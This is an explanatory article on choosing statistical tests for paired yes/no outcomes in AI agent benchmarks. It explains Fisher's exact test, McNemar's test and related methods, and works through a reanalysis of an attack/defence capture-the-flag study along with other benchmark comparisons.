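# Statistical tests for paired outcomes in agent benchmarks: Fisher's exact test, McNemar's test and mixed-effects models

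## What makes the outcomes of an agent benchmark paired?

An agent benchmark is a collection of tasks for testing AI agents. These are programs in which a language model works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a command line. In many benchmarks, each run is scored as a success or a failure, based for example on whether the agent's code passed its tests or whether the agent broke into a machine. Researchers compare two agents by their success rates. But a benchmark has a limited number of tasks, and the same agent can succeed at a task on one run and fail it on the next, so a difference between the two rates may be due to luck. Statistical tests measure how likely luck alone would be to produce a difference as large as the one observed.

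Fisher's exact test compares two separate groups of yes/no outcomes, while McNemar's test compares yes/no outcomes that come in pairs. Mixed-effects models are regressions that can handle more complex groupings, such as many runs on a few machines. Which method fits depends on how the outcomes were produced.

A matched pair is two yes/no outcomes linked by a shared task, machine or match. For example, *Understanding the Impact of Geometric Foundation Models on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) compares two robot-control models on the same trials under identical conditions, so every trial produces one outcome for each model. If each model had run on separate trials, the outcomes would have formed two unpaired groups.

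*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an invented example in which a plain prompt to a language model and a method called DRAGO attempt the same 20 problems. Both solve 7 of the problems, DRAGO alone solves 8, the plain prompt alone solves 1, and neither solves the other 4. A pair of outcomes is discordant when exactly one of them is a success, so this example has 9 discordant pairs. DRAGO solves 15 problems in total and the plain prompt solves 8. The gap of 7 comes entirely from the discordant pairs (8 minus 1), because the other 11 problems add the same amount to both totals.

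The two outcomes in a pair are often positively correlated, meaning that success in one makes success in the other more likely. For example, DRAGO solves 7 of the 8 problems that the plain prompt solves, but only 8 of the other 12. In real benchmarks, this usually happens because some tasks are easy for every agent and some are hard for every agent. Correlation can also be negative. If one agent attacks a computer and another defends it, success for one means failure for the other. If knowing one outcome doesn't change the chances of the other, the two are independent.

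### What a test can get wrong

A test starts from a null hypothesis, normally the statement that there is no difference. For a coin, the null hypothesis might be that heads and tails are equally likely. Suppose ten tosses give nine heads. The p-value is the probability, worked out as if the null hypothesis were true, of a result at least as lopsided as the one observed. Ten tosses can fall in 1,024 equally likely ways, and 22 of those have nine or ten of a kind, so p is 22/1,024, or about 0.021. (This is not the probability that the coin is fair. That would also depend on how common loaded coins are.)

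Researchers choose a significance level, most often 0.05, and reject the null hypothesis when the p-value falls below it. The false-positive rate is how often a test rejects a true null hypothesis. With a lot of data, this rate is usually close to the significance level, but with only ten coin tosses it is well below it. Eight heads give a p-value of 0.109, so the test rejects only when at least nine tosses land the same way. A fair coin does this about 2% of the time, less than the 5% that the significance level allows.

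Statisticians call such a test conservative because it rejects a true null hypothesis less often than its stated level. An anti-conservative test does so more often, so at a stated level of 5% its false alarm rate is above 5%. Being conservative lowers a test's power, the probability that it detects a real difference. If the coin is loaded to land heads 80% of the time, ten tosses lead to a rejection in only about 38% of attempts.

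### Twenty-three matches on Hack The Box

Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, studied whether AI agents are better at attacking computers or at defending them. They recognised that their data were paired but still analysed them with Fisher's test. They also published the result of every match, so anyone can reanalyse the data with a different method.

The matches took place on Hack The Box, an online platform for practising hacking, in a game mode called Cyber Mayhem. The mode is an attack/defence version of capture-the-flag, a contest in which players break into deliberately vulnerable machines to retrieve hidden strings of text. Each team receives full administrator ("root") access to its own machines and has to secure them while it attacks the other team's, as Gordon explains in *Battlegrounds*, the platform's guide to the game. Gordon describes games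 with eight machines, but in the study each team had one, and the two machines in a match were identical.

Each team had a red agent that attacked the opponent's machine and a blue agent that simultaneously defended the team's own. All four agents in a match ran on the same language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, through an open-source framework called CAI. The red agent received only its target's address, while the blue agent received the root password of the machine it protected. The red agent's instructions prohibited denial-of-service attacks and brute-force password guessing. The blue agent could not change passwords or block all incoming connections, and it had to keep the services running, which the platform checked during play. Each match lasted 15 minutes.

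There were 23 matches and so 46 team deployments. Balassone and colleagues say there were not more because Hack The Box discontinued Battlegrounds in June 2025. For each deployment, they recorded whether the attack and the defence had succeeded, and they judged the defence by three increasingly strict standards.

| Outcome | What counts as a success | Successes out of 46 | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
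| Initial access | The red agent obtains a shell, a logged-in session or the ability to run code on the opponent's machine | 13 | 28.3% |
| Patch | The blue agent fixes at least one flaw on its own machine | 25 | 54.3% |
| Operational defence | The blue agent fixes a flaw and the service stays fully available | 11 | 23.9% |
| Complete defence | The same, with no intrusion at all | 7 | 15.2% |

The three defensive outcomes are nested, since every complete defence is also an operational defence and every operational defence is also a patch. Of the 25 teams that patched something, 14 failed the availability condition, sometimes because the blue agent had altered a part of the system that was not vulnerable, such as the remote-login settings. In 4 of the remaining 11 cases, the opponent still got in (a recalculation from the published match results). A complete defence does not always reflect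 how well a team defended, because the definition also includes teams whose attacker never found a way in.

The 28.3% and 54.3% rates are not estimates of what current agents can do, since the model dates from May 2025 and Anthropic retired it on 15 June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. The design is still useful, and other benchmarks can easily reproduce it. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), for instance, has attack/defence contests as one of its five categories.

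### One set of results, two tables

The main comparison in the study is between initial access and patching. The null hypothesis is that agents achieve the two at the same rate. Fisher's test needs the results in an unpaired table, which counts successes and failures for each group and discards who was matched with whom:

| | Success | Failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | 13 | 33 | 46 |
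| Patch | 25 | 21 | 46 |

The table counts its 92 outcomes, two for each deployment, as separate observations. Balassone and colleagues obtained a p-value of 0.0193 from it, below their significance level of 0.05, and concluded that patching succeeds more often than intrusion. The same test showed no significant difference between initial access and operational defence (p = 0.8127) or between initial access and complete defence (p = 0.2057).

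A paired table counts pairs instead. Each deployment goes into one of four cells according to both of its outcomes. The study does not include such a table, but the match results are enough to build one, and the counts below are a recalculation from them:

| | Patch | No patch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | 8 | 5 | 13 |
| No initial access | 17 | 16 | 33 |
| Total | 25 | 21 | 46 |

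Now the total is 46, the number of pairs. The margins contain the old table, with 13 and 33 for the attack and 25 and 21 for the defence. The four inner cells are new information. Eight teams both got in and patched, 16 did neither, and the other 22 pairs are discordant, with 17 teams that only patched and 5 that only got in. As in the example with 20 problems, the whole difference between the two rates comes from the discordant pairs. Subtracting 5 from 17 gives 12, and 12 out of 46 is the 26-point gap between 28.3% and 54.3%.

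The unpaired table does not determine the paired one. With 13 successes on one side and 25 on the other, anywhere from 0 to 13 of the 46 teams could have managed both, so 14 different paired tables are possible. The number of discordant pairs ranges from 38 if no team managed both to 12 if 13 teams did. Fisher's test, applied to the unpaired table, gives the same p-value for all 14. If access and patching were independent, we would expect about 7 teams to manage both (13 × 25 / 46). The actual number is 8, so the two outcomes have only a slight tendency to go together in this study.

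These outcomes can be paired in more than one way. The table above pairs the red and blue agents of the same team, which share a framework instance and a match. One could also pair the red agent of one team with the blue agent of the other team that it met on the same machine. This second pairing is arguably closer to what "attack against defence" means, because the two agents interfere with each other. Pairing by attacked machine gives the same four counts, 8, 5, 17 and 16, but that is partly a coincidence.

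The match on a machine named Jayne shows why. Team 1 broke into Team 2's machine and patched its own, while Team 2 did neither. Matching by team gives one pair with two successes and one pair with none. Matching by machine gives two discordant pairs, because Team 2's machine was broken into but not patched, and Team 1's was patched but not broken into. The opposite happens in the first of two matches on a machine named Juggler, where two pairs that are discordant by team become one double success and one double failure by machine. The two changes cancel out, and in the other 21 matches the choice doesn't affect the counts.

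Balassone and colleagues describe the pairing in a third way. They write that each match yields two team outcomes on the same target in the same time window, which makes the pair the two teams rather than the two roles. This pairing is also real, because both teams face the same machine, and it means the 46 deployments are not independent. For the comparison they went on to test, though, the relevant pair is one attack and one defence.

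### The reason for using Fisher's test

Balassone and colleagues acknowledge in their methods section that paired data typically call for McNemar's test or a mixed-effects model. They say they deliberately chose Fisher's test as "a more conservative approach that makes finding significant differences harder, not easier". They argue that this strengthens their findings, because if a difference is significant even when the test treats the observations as independent, a proper paired analysis would only amplify it. They also report that they completed their statistical analysis plan before collecting any data.

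They are a little more guarded in their conclusion than in their methods section, writing that stronger effects "might emerge" under a formal paired analysis with larger samples. In the later conference version, *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) still state in the methods section that Fisher's test is more conservative, but they drop the sentence about amplification from that section.

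Whether the shortcut errs on the side of caution depends on how the outcomes within a pair are correlated.

### Two roles or two systems

Most paired comparisons of AI agents instead run two systems, or two versions of one system, on the same task to see which does better. In *TeamBench*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied teams of agents in which a planner reads the requirements, an executor does the work and a verifier approves or rejects it. One of their questions was whether it matters how the roles are kept apart, so they compared teams that had only their instructions to go by with teams in which the operating system blocked each agent from doing the others' jobs.

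The two runs in each pair had the same model, task and seed. The seed is a number that fixes the random choices of the program that generates the task, so both runs started from identical files. The set-up was the only planned difference between them. There were 148 pairs. Teams with instructions alone passed 42.7% of their runs and teams with enforced roles passed 40.5%, and McNemar's test found no significant difference.

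The same layout can be used to compare models. In *GameEngineBench* (2026), a benchmark of programming tasks in a game engine, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 attempted the same 110 tasks. With Claude at its "max" setting and GPT-5.5 at "high", Claude alone solved 21 tasks and GPT-5.5 alone solved 8. Both models had the same result on the other 81.

Researchers do not entirely agree on when outcomes on the same task are paired. *NeutronGym* (2026), a benchmark in which agents design instruments for neutron experiments, mostly uses McNemar's test for its comparisons. However, it uses Fisher's exact test to compare two ways of running an agent on the same set of tasks, on the grounds that the two arms "are separate episodes, not paired trials". This reason seems weak, because the two runs in a TeamBench pair are also separate episodes. The outcomes in a pair are related because the task is equally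 difficult for both runs, whether or not they happen together. Under the definition of a matched pair given above, the two arms in *NeutronGym* are matched.

The null hypothesis of equal success rates is harder to interpret when the paired outcomes come from two roles instead of two systems. When two systems attempt the same task, one grader applies the same standard to both. If the systems are equally good, swapping their names on any task should leave the expected data unchanged, so the null hypothesis has an obvious meaning. The outcomes for an attacker and a defender can't be swapped this way, because "got into the opponent's machine" and "fixed a flaw on its own machine" are different achievements with different definitions. There is no particular reason to expect equally skilled attackers and defenders to reach them equally often.

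In the Hack The Box matches, the definitions favoured the blue agent. It could log in with the root password and read the configuration files, while the red agent had to find a way in from outside. The blue agent needed to fix only one flaw, however many remained, and the fix counted even if the attacker would never have used that flaw. The platform does not list the flaws on each machine, so we don't know what share of them either agent found. The significant result therefore applies only to the two rates under these definitions and within 15 minutes, and does not establish that the model is better at defending than at attacking.

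The study's own results also support this. Attack succeeded 13 times and patching 25 times. When a defence must also leave the service fully available, defence successes fall to 11, slightly fewer than attack's, although the agents and matches are the same. Balassone and colleagues similarly write that the apparent superiority of defence may come from unrealistic criteria. Switching to McNemar's test would not solve this problem because, like Fisher's test, it takes the two definitions of success as given.

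## How do Fisher's exact test and McNemar's test work?

Both tests treat some of the counts in a table as fixed and calculate how the others would vary by chance. Fisher's test fixes the row and column totals of the unpaired table, and McNemar's test fixes the number of discordant pairs.

### Fisher's exact test

Ronald Fisher explained the idea in 1935 with an experiment about tea. A woman says she can taste whether the milk or the tea went into a cup first. She gets eight cups in random order, knows that four of them had the milk first, and has to pick out those four. There are 70 ways to choose four cups out of eight. If she is guessing, all 70 are equally likely, so she has a 1 in 70 chance (0.014) of getting all four right, and a perfect score would be fairly strong evidence for her claim. There are 16 ways to get three right and one wrong, so her chance of getting at least three right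 by guessing is 17 in 70 (0.24), and a score of three would be almost no evidence.

The same counting works for the agent runs in the Hack The Box study, which has 92 outcomes, 38 of them successes. If attacks and patches succeed at the same rate and all the outcomes are independent, every set of 38 outcomes is equally likely to be the set of successes. We can then count the sets that contain 13 or fewer attacks.

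Suppose the two groups have $n_1$ and $n_2$ outcomes and there are $s$ successes in total. The probability that exactly $x$ of the successes fall in the first group is

$$P(x) = \frac{\binom{n_1}{x}\binom{n_2}{s-x}}{\binom{n_1+n_2}{s}}$$

where $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ items from $n$. The top of the fraction counts the sets with $x$ successes in the first group and the rest in the second, and the bottom counts all possible sets. Statisticians call this the hypergeometric distribution.

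The test fixes the total number of successes to remove the unknown success rate from the formula. If the common rate is $\theta$, every arrangement of 38 successes and 54 failures has the same probability, $\theta^{38}(1-\theta)^{54}$, so this factor cancels out.

In the study, both groups have 46 outcomes and $s$ is 38. The most likely split is 19 successes each, with a probability of 0.168. The p-value adds up the probabilities of all splits that are no more likely than the observed one. On the side where attack does worse, these are (recalculated):

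| Successful attacks | Successful patches | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 25 | 0.00686 |
| 12 | 26 | 0.00212 |
| 11 | 27 | 0.00054 |
| 10 or fewer | 28 or more | 0.00013 |
| Total | | 0.00965 |

The splits in which attack does better by the same margins add another 0.00965. The total is 0.0193, the p-value that Balassone and colleagues reported.

Fay and Hunsberger (2019), in *Practical Valid Inferences for the Two-Sample Binomial Problem*, describe a second way to count both directions, which doubles the smaller one-sided probability instead of adding up the unlikely splits. The two versions agree when the groups are the same size, because the distribution is then symmetric, but they can differ when the sizes are unequal. The statistics packages R and SAS use the sum of unlikely splits for the p-value but derive the confidence interval from the doubled version, so a p-value just under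 0.05 can appear next to a 95% interval that still includes "no difference".

### A comparison that suits Fisher's test

Fisher's test suits comparisons between two groups of separate runs. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) collects such data on its cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for an agent to attack. One range, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Claude Mythos Preview solved the range in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 solved it in 3 of 10.

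These attempts share a task but do not form matched pairs, because nothing connects the fourth attempt by one model with the fourth attempt by the other. Pairing matters when tasks vary in difficulty, but here all 20 attempts face the same difficulty. The conclusion applies only to this range.

The 9 successes could fall among the 20 attempts in 167,960 ways. GPT-5.5 gets exactly three successes in 25,200 of those ways, two in 5,400, one in 450 and none in 10. These add up to 31,060, and doubling that to include equally uneven splits in the other direction gives 62,120. Dividing by 167,960 gives a p-value of 0.37 (a recalculation from AISI's counts).

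So if the two models were equally good at this range, a gap of three or more successes would still be quite ordinary. The counts don't establish that Mythos Preview is better at it or that the models are equal. The earlier checkpoint of Mythos Preview also solved the range in 3 of 10 attempts, so a comparison between the two checkpoints has the same p-value. There is other evidence that the newer checkpoint is stronger, since it solved AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. A test on one range's successes and failures leaves out that result and how far the failed attempts got.

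### Why an exact test is conservative

Fay and Hunsberger count at least four meanings of "exact" in the literature. They call a test exact if it wrongly rejects at most as often as its stated level, so an exact test at the 5% level can wrongly reject less than 5% of the time. Fisher's test is exact in this sense, and usually wrongly rejects much less often than its stated level.

As with the ten coin tosses, this happens because successes come in whole numbers. With nine successes in total on the cyber range, a 3–6 split has a p-value of 0.37, a 2–7 split has 0.070 and a 1–8 split has 0.005. A test at the 5% level therefore rejects only at 1–8 or 0–9, which equally good models would produce about 0.5% of the time. The other totals leave similar gaps between possible p-values. If both models had a 50% chance of success on each attempt, Fisher's test with ten attempts each would reject in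 only 1.3% of experiments (recalculated by adding up all possible results). The attempts in this calculation are independent, so pairing doesn't cause the conservatism.

Larger samples narrow the gaps between possible p-values but do not close them. In the Hack The Box study, the observed split of 13 intrusions and 25 patches has a p-value of 0.0193. With one more intrusion and one fewer patch, the p-value would have been 0.056 (recalculated), and the headline finding would not have been significant at the 0.05 level. The observed split is therefore the least extreme significant result possible with 38 successes. Given that total and independent outcomes, the test rejects a true null hypothesis 1.9% of the time.

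A test could reach a false positive rate of exactly 5% by drawing a random number to decide borderline results. The drawback, as Fay and Hunsberger show, is that two researchers who analyse the same data can reach opposite decisions. With 1 success out of 6 in one group and 7 out of 9 in the other, a one-sided test of this kind at the 2.5% level rejects the null hypothesis 70.3% of the time, so the two researchers would have a 41.7% chance of disagreeing.

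Because success counts are whole numbers, an extra run can also reduce the power of Fisher's test to detect a real difference. With four runs per model and a one-sided test at the 2.5% level, the test rejects only when one model succeeds every time and the other never does. If the weaker model gets a fifth run, the test still rejects only in the most extreme case, but now that model has to fail five times instead of four.

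### Barnard's and Boschloo's tests

In the tea experiment, the design fixes both sets of totals, because there are four cups of each kind and the woman must pick four. In an agent benchmark, researchers fix only the number of runs each model gets, not how many succeed. George Barnard proposed in 1945 that a test should let the number of successes vary.

With ten attempts per model, each model can have between 0 and 10 successes, so there are 121 possible results. If both models have the same success rate, say 30%, we can calculate the probability of each result and add up the probabilities of those at least as extreme as the one observed. The true rate is unknown, so we repeat this for every rate from 0 to 100% and take the largest sum as the p-value. This ensures that the test wrongly rejects the hypothesis of equal rates no more often than its stated level, whatever the common rate is.

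The remaining choice is how to rank the 121 results from most to least extreme. Barnard started with the most extreme result and kept adding whichever neighbouring result gave the lowest p-value. Many programs instead rank by the difference between the two rates, divided by its estimated standard error. All of these tests are sometimes called "Barnard's test", so anyone who reports one should say how they ranked the results.

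In 1970, R. D. Boschloo suggested ranking the possible results by their Fisher's p-values. For the 2–7 split on the cyber range, Fisher's p-value is 0.070. Equally good models would produce a Fisher's p-value that low at most 4.1% of the time, so Boschloo's p-value is 0.041. This adjustment can lower a p-value but never raise it, because Fisher's test is already guaranteed not to reject too often. Boschloo's test therefore detects every difference that Fisher's test detects, and sometimes more. For the actual 3–6 split, Boschloo's test and Barnard's test, with the standardised difference as its ranking, both give about 0.26 instead of Fisher's 0.37 (recalculated), which is still far from significant.

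Statisticians have disagreed for decades about whether to fix the total number of successes. As Fay and Hunsberger recount, Frank Yates argued for fixing it because it contains very little information about the difference between the groups. He also thought that the case for the other tests relied too heavily on fixed significance levels. If researchers report the p-value rather than only whether it falls below 0.05, the gaps between possible p-values matter less. Most discussants of his paper agreed with him, including Barnard, who had changed his mind.

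Fay and Hunsberger recommend Fisher's test when speed matters and a test of Barnard's type when power matters. Speed is rarely a concern with a few dozen runs, and benchmarks do not fix the total number of successes, so there is a good case for Boschloo's test when the runs are independent. Barnard's and Boschloo's tests reduce the conservatism that comes from counts being whole numbers, but like Fisher's test, they assume two separate groups and so do not account for pairing.

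### McNemar's test

The psychologist Quinn McNemar published his test in 1947, in a note on comparing two percentages that come from the same people. It starts from the paired table. Let $a$ be the number of pairs in which both outcomes are successes, $b$ the number in which only the first is, $c$ the number in which only the second is, and $d$ the number in which neither is. With $N$ pairs, the difference between the two success rates is

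$$\frac{a+b}{N} - \frac{a+c}{N} = \frac{b-c}{N}$$

Pairs in which both succeed count equally toward both success rates, so they cancel when one rate is subtracted from the other. The two true success rates are therefore equal exactly when a pair is as likely to be a success for only the first as for only the second. Under the null hypothesis that the true rates are equal, each discordant pair is like the toss of a fair coin. If there are $n = b + c$ discordant pairs, $b$ follows the same binomial distribution as the number of heads in $n$ tosses.

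In the Hack The Box study, $b$ is 5 (teams that only got in) and $c$ is 17 (teams that only patched). The test checks whether 22 tosses of a fair coin would plausibly give a split as uneven as 5 and 17.

The coin-toss model also works when some tasks are much harder than others. Suppose two equally good agents each have a 90% chance of success on an easy task. The probability that the first succeeds and the second fails is 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09, and the reverse has the same probability. On a harder task where each has a 50% chance, both probabilities are 0.25. Discordant pairs are more common on the harder task, but on both tasks either agent is equally likely to be the one that succeeds. McNemar's test therefore requires no adjustment for differences in task difficulty, as long as the pairs are independent.

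The other 24 pairs don't affect the p-value, but they do affect the size of the difference. With 400 more teams in which both agents succeeded or both failed, the p-value would be the same, but the gap between the two rates would shrink from 26 percentage points to less than 3.

### Four versions of the p-value

The **exact version** adds up binomial probabilities:

$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{\min(b,c)} \binom{n}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{n}$$

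If $b$ and $c$ are equal, the p-value is simply 1. Twenty-two tosses can fall in 4,194,304 ways, and 35,443 of them have five heads or fewer. Dividing and doubling gives 0.0169. (This and the other three p-values for the study are recalculations, not results that Balassone and colleagues reported.)

The **mid-p version** counts only half the probability of the observed result in each direction. The probability of exactly five heads is 26,334/4,194,304, or 0.0063. Subtracting half of that from each side removes 0.0063 in total, which leaves a p-value of 0.0106. The reasoning is that the observed result lies on the border between "less extreme" and "more extreme", so counting all of it overstates the p-value.

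The **chi-square version** is McNemar's original. It replaces the binomial distribution with a smooth curve that resembles it when there are many discordant pairs:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

For 5 and 17 this is 144/22, or 6.55, and the corresponding p-value is 0.0105. Anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

The **continuity-corrected version**, which Allen Edwards proposed in 1948, subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it:

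$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}$$

This gives a test statistic of 121/22, or 5.5, and a p-value of 0.0190. The correction brings the chi-squared approximation closer to the exact test, so it also brings back the conservatism that comes from counts being whole numbers.

The chi-square test for an unpaired table has a similar correction, named after Yates, and Balassone and colleagues seem to have used it. Alongside Fisher's test, they reported a chi-square statistic of 5.425 (p = 0.0199), which matches the corrected formula. Without the correction, the p-value would be 0.0111 (recalculated). Because the corrected chi-square test is designed to approximate Fisher's test, the agreement between their two results is not much of a check.

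All four versions of McNemar's test show a significant difference in the study, but on other data the choice of version can decide whether the result is significant. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) gives two medical examples. In the first, doctors tested 21 children for overly sensitive airways before and after a stem cell transplant. One child had the condition both times, one had it only before and seven had it only after, so there were eight discordant pairs. The exact p-value is 18/256, or 0.0703, and the mid-p-value is 10/256, or 0.0391.

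The second example concerns 161 patients with myeloma, a blood cancer. Sixty-five had a complete response before a further course of treatment and 75 had one after it. As in the Hack The Box study, there are 22 discordant pairs, but here 6 patients had a complete response only before the treatment and 16 had one only after it.

| Version | Children (1 and 7) | Myeloma patients (6 and 16) | Hack The Box (5 and 17) |
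|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.0703 | 0.0525 | 0.0169 |
| Continuity-corrected | 0.0771 | 0.0550 | 0.0190 |
| Mid-p | 0.0391 | 0.0347 | 0.0106 |
| Chi-square | 0.0339 | 0.0330 | 0.0105 |

The last two columns show that moving one team from "only patched" to "only got in" would triple the exact p-value and raise it above 0.05, although the mid-p and chi-square versions would still be significant. The columns also show that McNemar's test gives the same result for 161 patients as for 46 teams if the discordant pairs are the same.

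### Which version to use

The traditional advice is to use the chi-square version for large samples and the exact version for small ones. Fagerland and colleagues checked this by calculating how often each version wrongly rejects the null hypothesis at the 5% level. They added up the probabilities of all possible tables, rather than simulating, for 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs, success rates from 0 to 100%, and five degrees of association between the paired outcomes. They also included an unconditional test, the paired counterpart of Barnard's test for unpaired tables. It lets the number of discordant pairs vary and takes the worst case.

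| Version | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate | Scenarios above 5% | Pairs needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 2.0% | 3.7% | None | 49 |
| Continuity-corrected | 1.9% | 3.6% | None | 50 |
| Mid-p | 3.5% | 4.95% | None | 43 |
| Unconditional | 3.7% | 4.95% | None | 43 |
| Chi-square | 4.3% | 5.4% | 29% | 42 |

The last column gives averages over 15 combinations of success rates and association, all with a true difference of 25 percentage points. Fagerland and colleagues include these numbers to compare the versions and warn against using them to plan a study. They also note that their scenarios include many success rates close to 0 or 100%, where none of the tests rejects often. The false-positive rates in a typical study should be closer to 5% than these averages are.

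The exact version is very conservative. Even with 65 to 100 pairs, its average false-positive rate was only 2.6%. The chi-square version's rate exceeded 5% in 4% of the scenarios with 10 to 30 pairs and in 52% of those with 65 to 100, but never by much. The traditional worry about using it for small samples therefore looks misplaced. Fagerland and colleagues advise against ever using the exact and continuity-corrected versions. They recommend the mid-p or unconditional version, or the chi-square version if rates slightly above 5% are acceptable. *TRIAGE*, a 2026 guide to evaluating clinical AI models, also says that the mid-p version is often preferred for small to moderate samples.

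The scenarios cover outcomes that are independent or positively correlated, but not negatively correlated ones, which matter for contests between agents. In the extreme case, one side succeeds exactly when the other fails, so every pair is discordant. With 22 such pairs, the mid-p version rejects at a split of 6 and 16 or anything more uneven, which a fair coin gives 5.2% of the time (recalculated). The mid-p version therefore doesn't strictly guarantee a false-positive rate of at most 5%, though the excess is small. Demanding that guarantee everywhere would be the wrong default, but anyone who needs it can use the unconditional test or accept the lower power of the exact version.

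### Equal rates and association

A common mistake is to run Fisher's test on the paired table. Statistical software accepts any two-by-two table, so it returns a p-value without a warning. For the Hack The Box results, with counts of 8, 5, 17 and 16, Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.74 (recalculated), while the exact McNemar test gives 0.0169.

The two tests have different null hypotheses, so their p-values don't contradict each other. Fisher's test on the paired table compares the patching rate among teams that got in (8 of 13, or 62%) with the rate among teams that didn't (17 of 33, or 52%). Its null hypothesis is that these two rates are equal in the long run, meaning that getting in and patching are not associated. McNemar's test compares the overall rate of getting in (28%) with the overall rate of patching (54%).

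An association between two agents' outcomes and a difference in their success rates can each occur without the other. Suppose two agents attempt 46 tasks, both succeed on 20, both fail on 20, and each succeeds alone on 3. Their success rates are identical, so McNemar's test gives a p-value of 1. Fisher's test on the same table gives a p-value below one in a million because the agents mostly solve the same tasks. That low p-value is not evidence that one agent is better.

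Balassone and colleagues avoided this mistake by using the unpaired table. The opposite mistake is to run McNemar's test on the unpaired table. The software would then treat the 33 failed attacks and the 25 successful patches as discordant pairs and report a meaningless p-value of about 0.29 (recalculated, chi-square version). Checking the table's grand total is an easy way to catch both mistakes. The total should equal the number of pairs for McNemar's test, here 46, and the number of separate outcomes for a comparison of rates with Fisher's test, here 92.

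## When is it conservative to treat matched results as independent?

Treating matched results as independent is conservative when the two outcomes in a pair tend to succeed or fail together, and anti-conservative when one tends to succeed where the other fails. Balassone and colleagues assumed the first case when they argued that a proper paired analysis would only amplify their result.

### The covariance term

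Variance measures how much a result would move around if researchers repeated the whole study many times. A single yes/no outcome with success probability $p$ has a variance of $p(1-p)$. For a difference between two success rates measured on the same $N$ pairs, the variance is

$$\text{Var}(\hat p_1 - \hat p_2) = \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2) - 2\,\text{Cov}}{N}, \qquad \text{Cov} = p_{\text{both}} - p_1 p_2$$

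The first two terms are the variances of the two outcomes. The covariance is the probability that both outcomes are successes minus what that probability would be if they were independent.

An unpaired test ignores the covariance between paired results. If the covariance is positive, the difference varies less than the test assumes, so the p-value is too large. If it is negative, the difference varies more, and the p-value is too small. If it is zero, ignoring it has no effect.

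Suppose two agents attempt the same 100 tasks, and each has a 90% chance of success on 50 easy tasks and a 10% chance on 50 hard ones, for an overall rate of 50%. An unpaired test would put the standard error of the difference at 7.1 percentage points, but the correct figure is 4.2. The unpaired figure is larger because it includes variation from one agent happening to get easier tasks than the other, which can't happen when both attempt the same tasks.

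At the opposite extreme, each game has exactly one winner, so the attack result determines the defence result. 46 games then give only 46 independent results, but the unpaired table counts 92. If the two sides are equally strong, Fisher's test at the 5% level would wrongly find a difference in about 10% of such studies, because the test is exact only for independent outcomes.

The correlation $\rho$ is the covariance rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. When the two success rates are equal, the true variance of their difference is $1-\rho$ times the variance an unpaired test uses. An unpaired test meant to reject beyond 1.96 standard errors therefore rejects beyond $1.96/\sqrt{1-\rho}$ true standard errors.

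In *Correcting Two-Sample z and t Tests for Correlation*, Zimmerman (2012) simulated this for the t test, which compares averages of numerical scores. Each condition below used 100 pairs, a 5% significance level and 50,000 simulated studies. The last two columns show how often each test detected the same small true difference.

| Correlation | False positives, unpaired | False positives, paired | Detections, unpaired | Detections, paired |
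|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | 12.1% | 5.0% | 32.2% | 19.0% |
| −0.3 | 8.6% | 5.0% | 30.8% | 22.7% |
| 0 | 5.3% | 5.2% | 28.8% | 28.3% |
| 0.3 | 2.0% | 4.9% | 25.5% | 38.3% |
| 0.6 | 0.3% | 4.9% | 19.1% | 59.6% |

The false-positive rates were almost the same with 25 and with 400 pairs, so a bigger study does not correct them. At a correlation of −0.6, the unpaired test rejects too often whether or not there is a difference, which makes it seem to detect more. At 0.6, it misses most of the differences that the paired test finds.

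Researchers who study couples and other pairs of people have written about this since the 1980s, as Gonzalez and Griffin (2023) recount. They add that the direction of the error depends on whether the comparison is within pairs or between them, which *Defining, Measuring, and Dealing with Nonindependence*, a set of teaching slides, shows in a table. Everything above applies to comparisons within pairs, such as husbands with wives or attack with defence. In comparisons between pairs, positive correlation makes the unpaired test anti-conservative and negative correlation makes it conservative. An agent benchmark would compare between pairs if both teams in each match ran the same model, with one model used in some matches and another in the rest. Two teams that met on an easy machine would both do well, and an unpaired test would count that one easy machine as two separate successes for their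 model.

### How strong the correlation can be

Two yes/no outcomes can't have just any correlation, because their success rates limit how often both can succeed. If one agent succeeds 28% of the time, both can succeed at most 28% of the time. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the resulting limits:

$$\rho_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{\min\{p_1(1-p_2),\ (1-p_1)p_2\}}{\max\{p_1(1-p_2),\ (1-p_1)p_2\}}}$$

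$$\rho_{\min} = -\sqrt{\frac{\min\{p_1p_2,\ (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\}}{\max\{p_1p_2,\ (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\}}}$$

A correlation of 1 is possible only if the two rates are equal, and −1 only if they add up to 100%.

The lower limit matters more for judging the shortcut because it restricts how much negative correlation can raise the false-positive rate. If both agents succeed 10% of the time, the correlation can't fall below −0.11, and an unpaired test at the 5% level has a false-positive rate of at most about 6.3% (by the large-sample formula above). The risk is greatest when success rates are near 50%, and fairly small on benchmarks where nearly all attempts fail or nearly all succeed.

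### Access and patching

In the Hack The Box study, the success rates of initial access and patching (28.3% and 54.3%) allow a correlation anywhere from −0.68 to 0.58. The published match results give 0.09. (This and all the other figures for the study in this section are recalculations, except where the text says that Balassone and colleagues reported them.)

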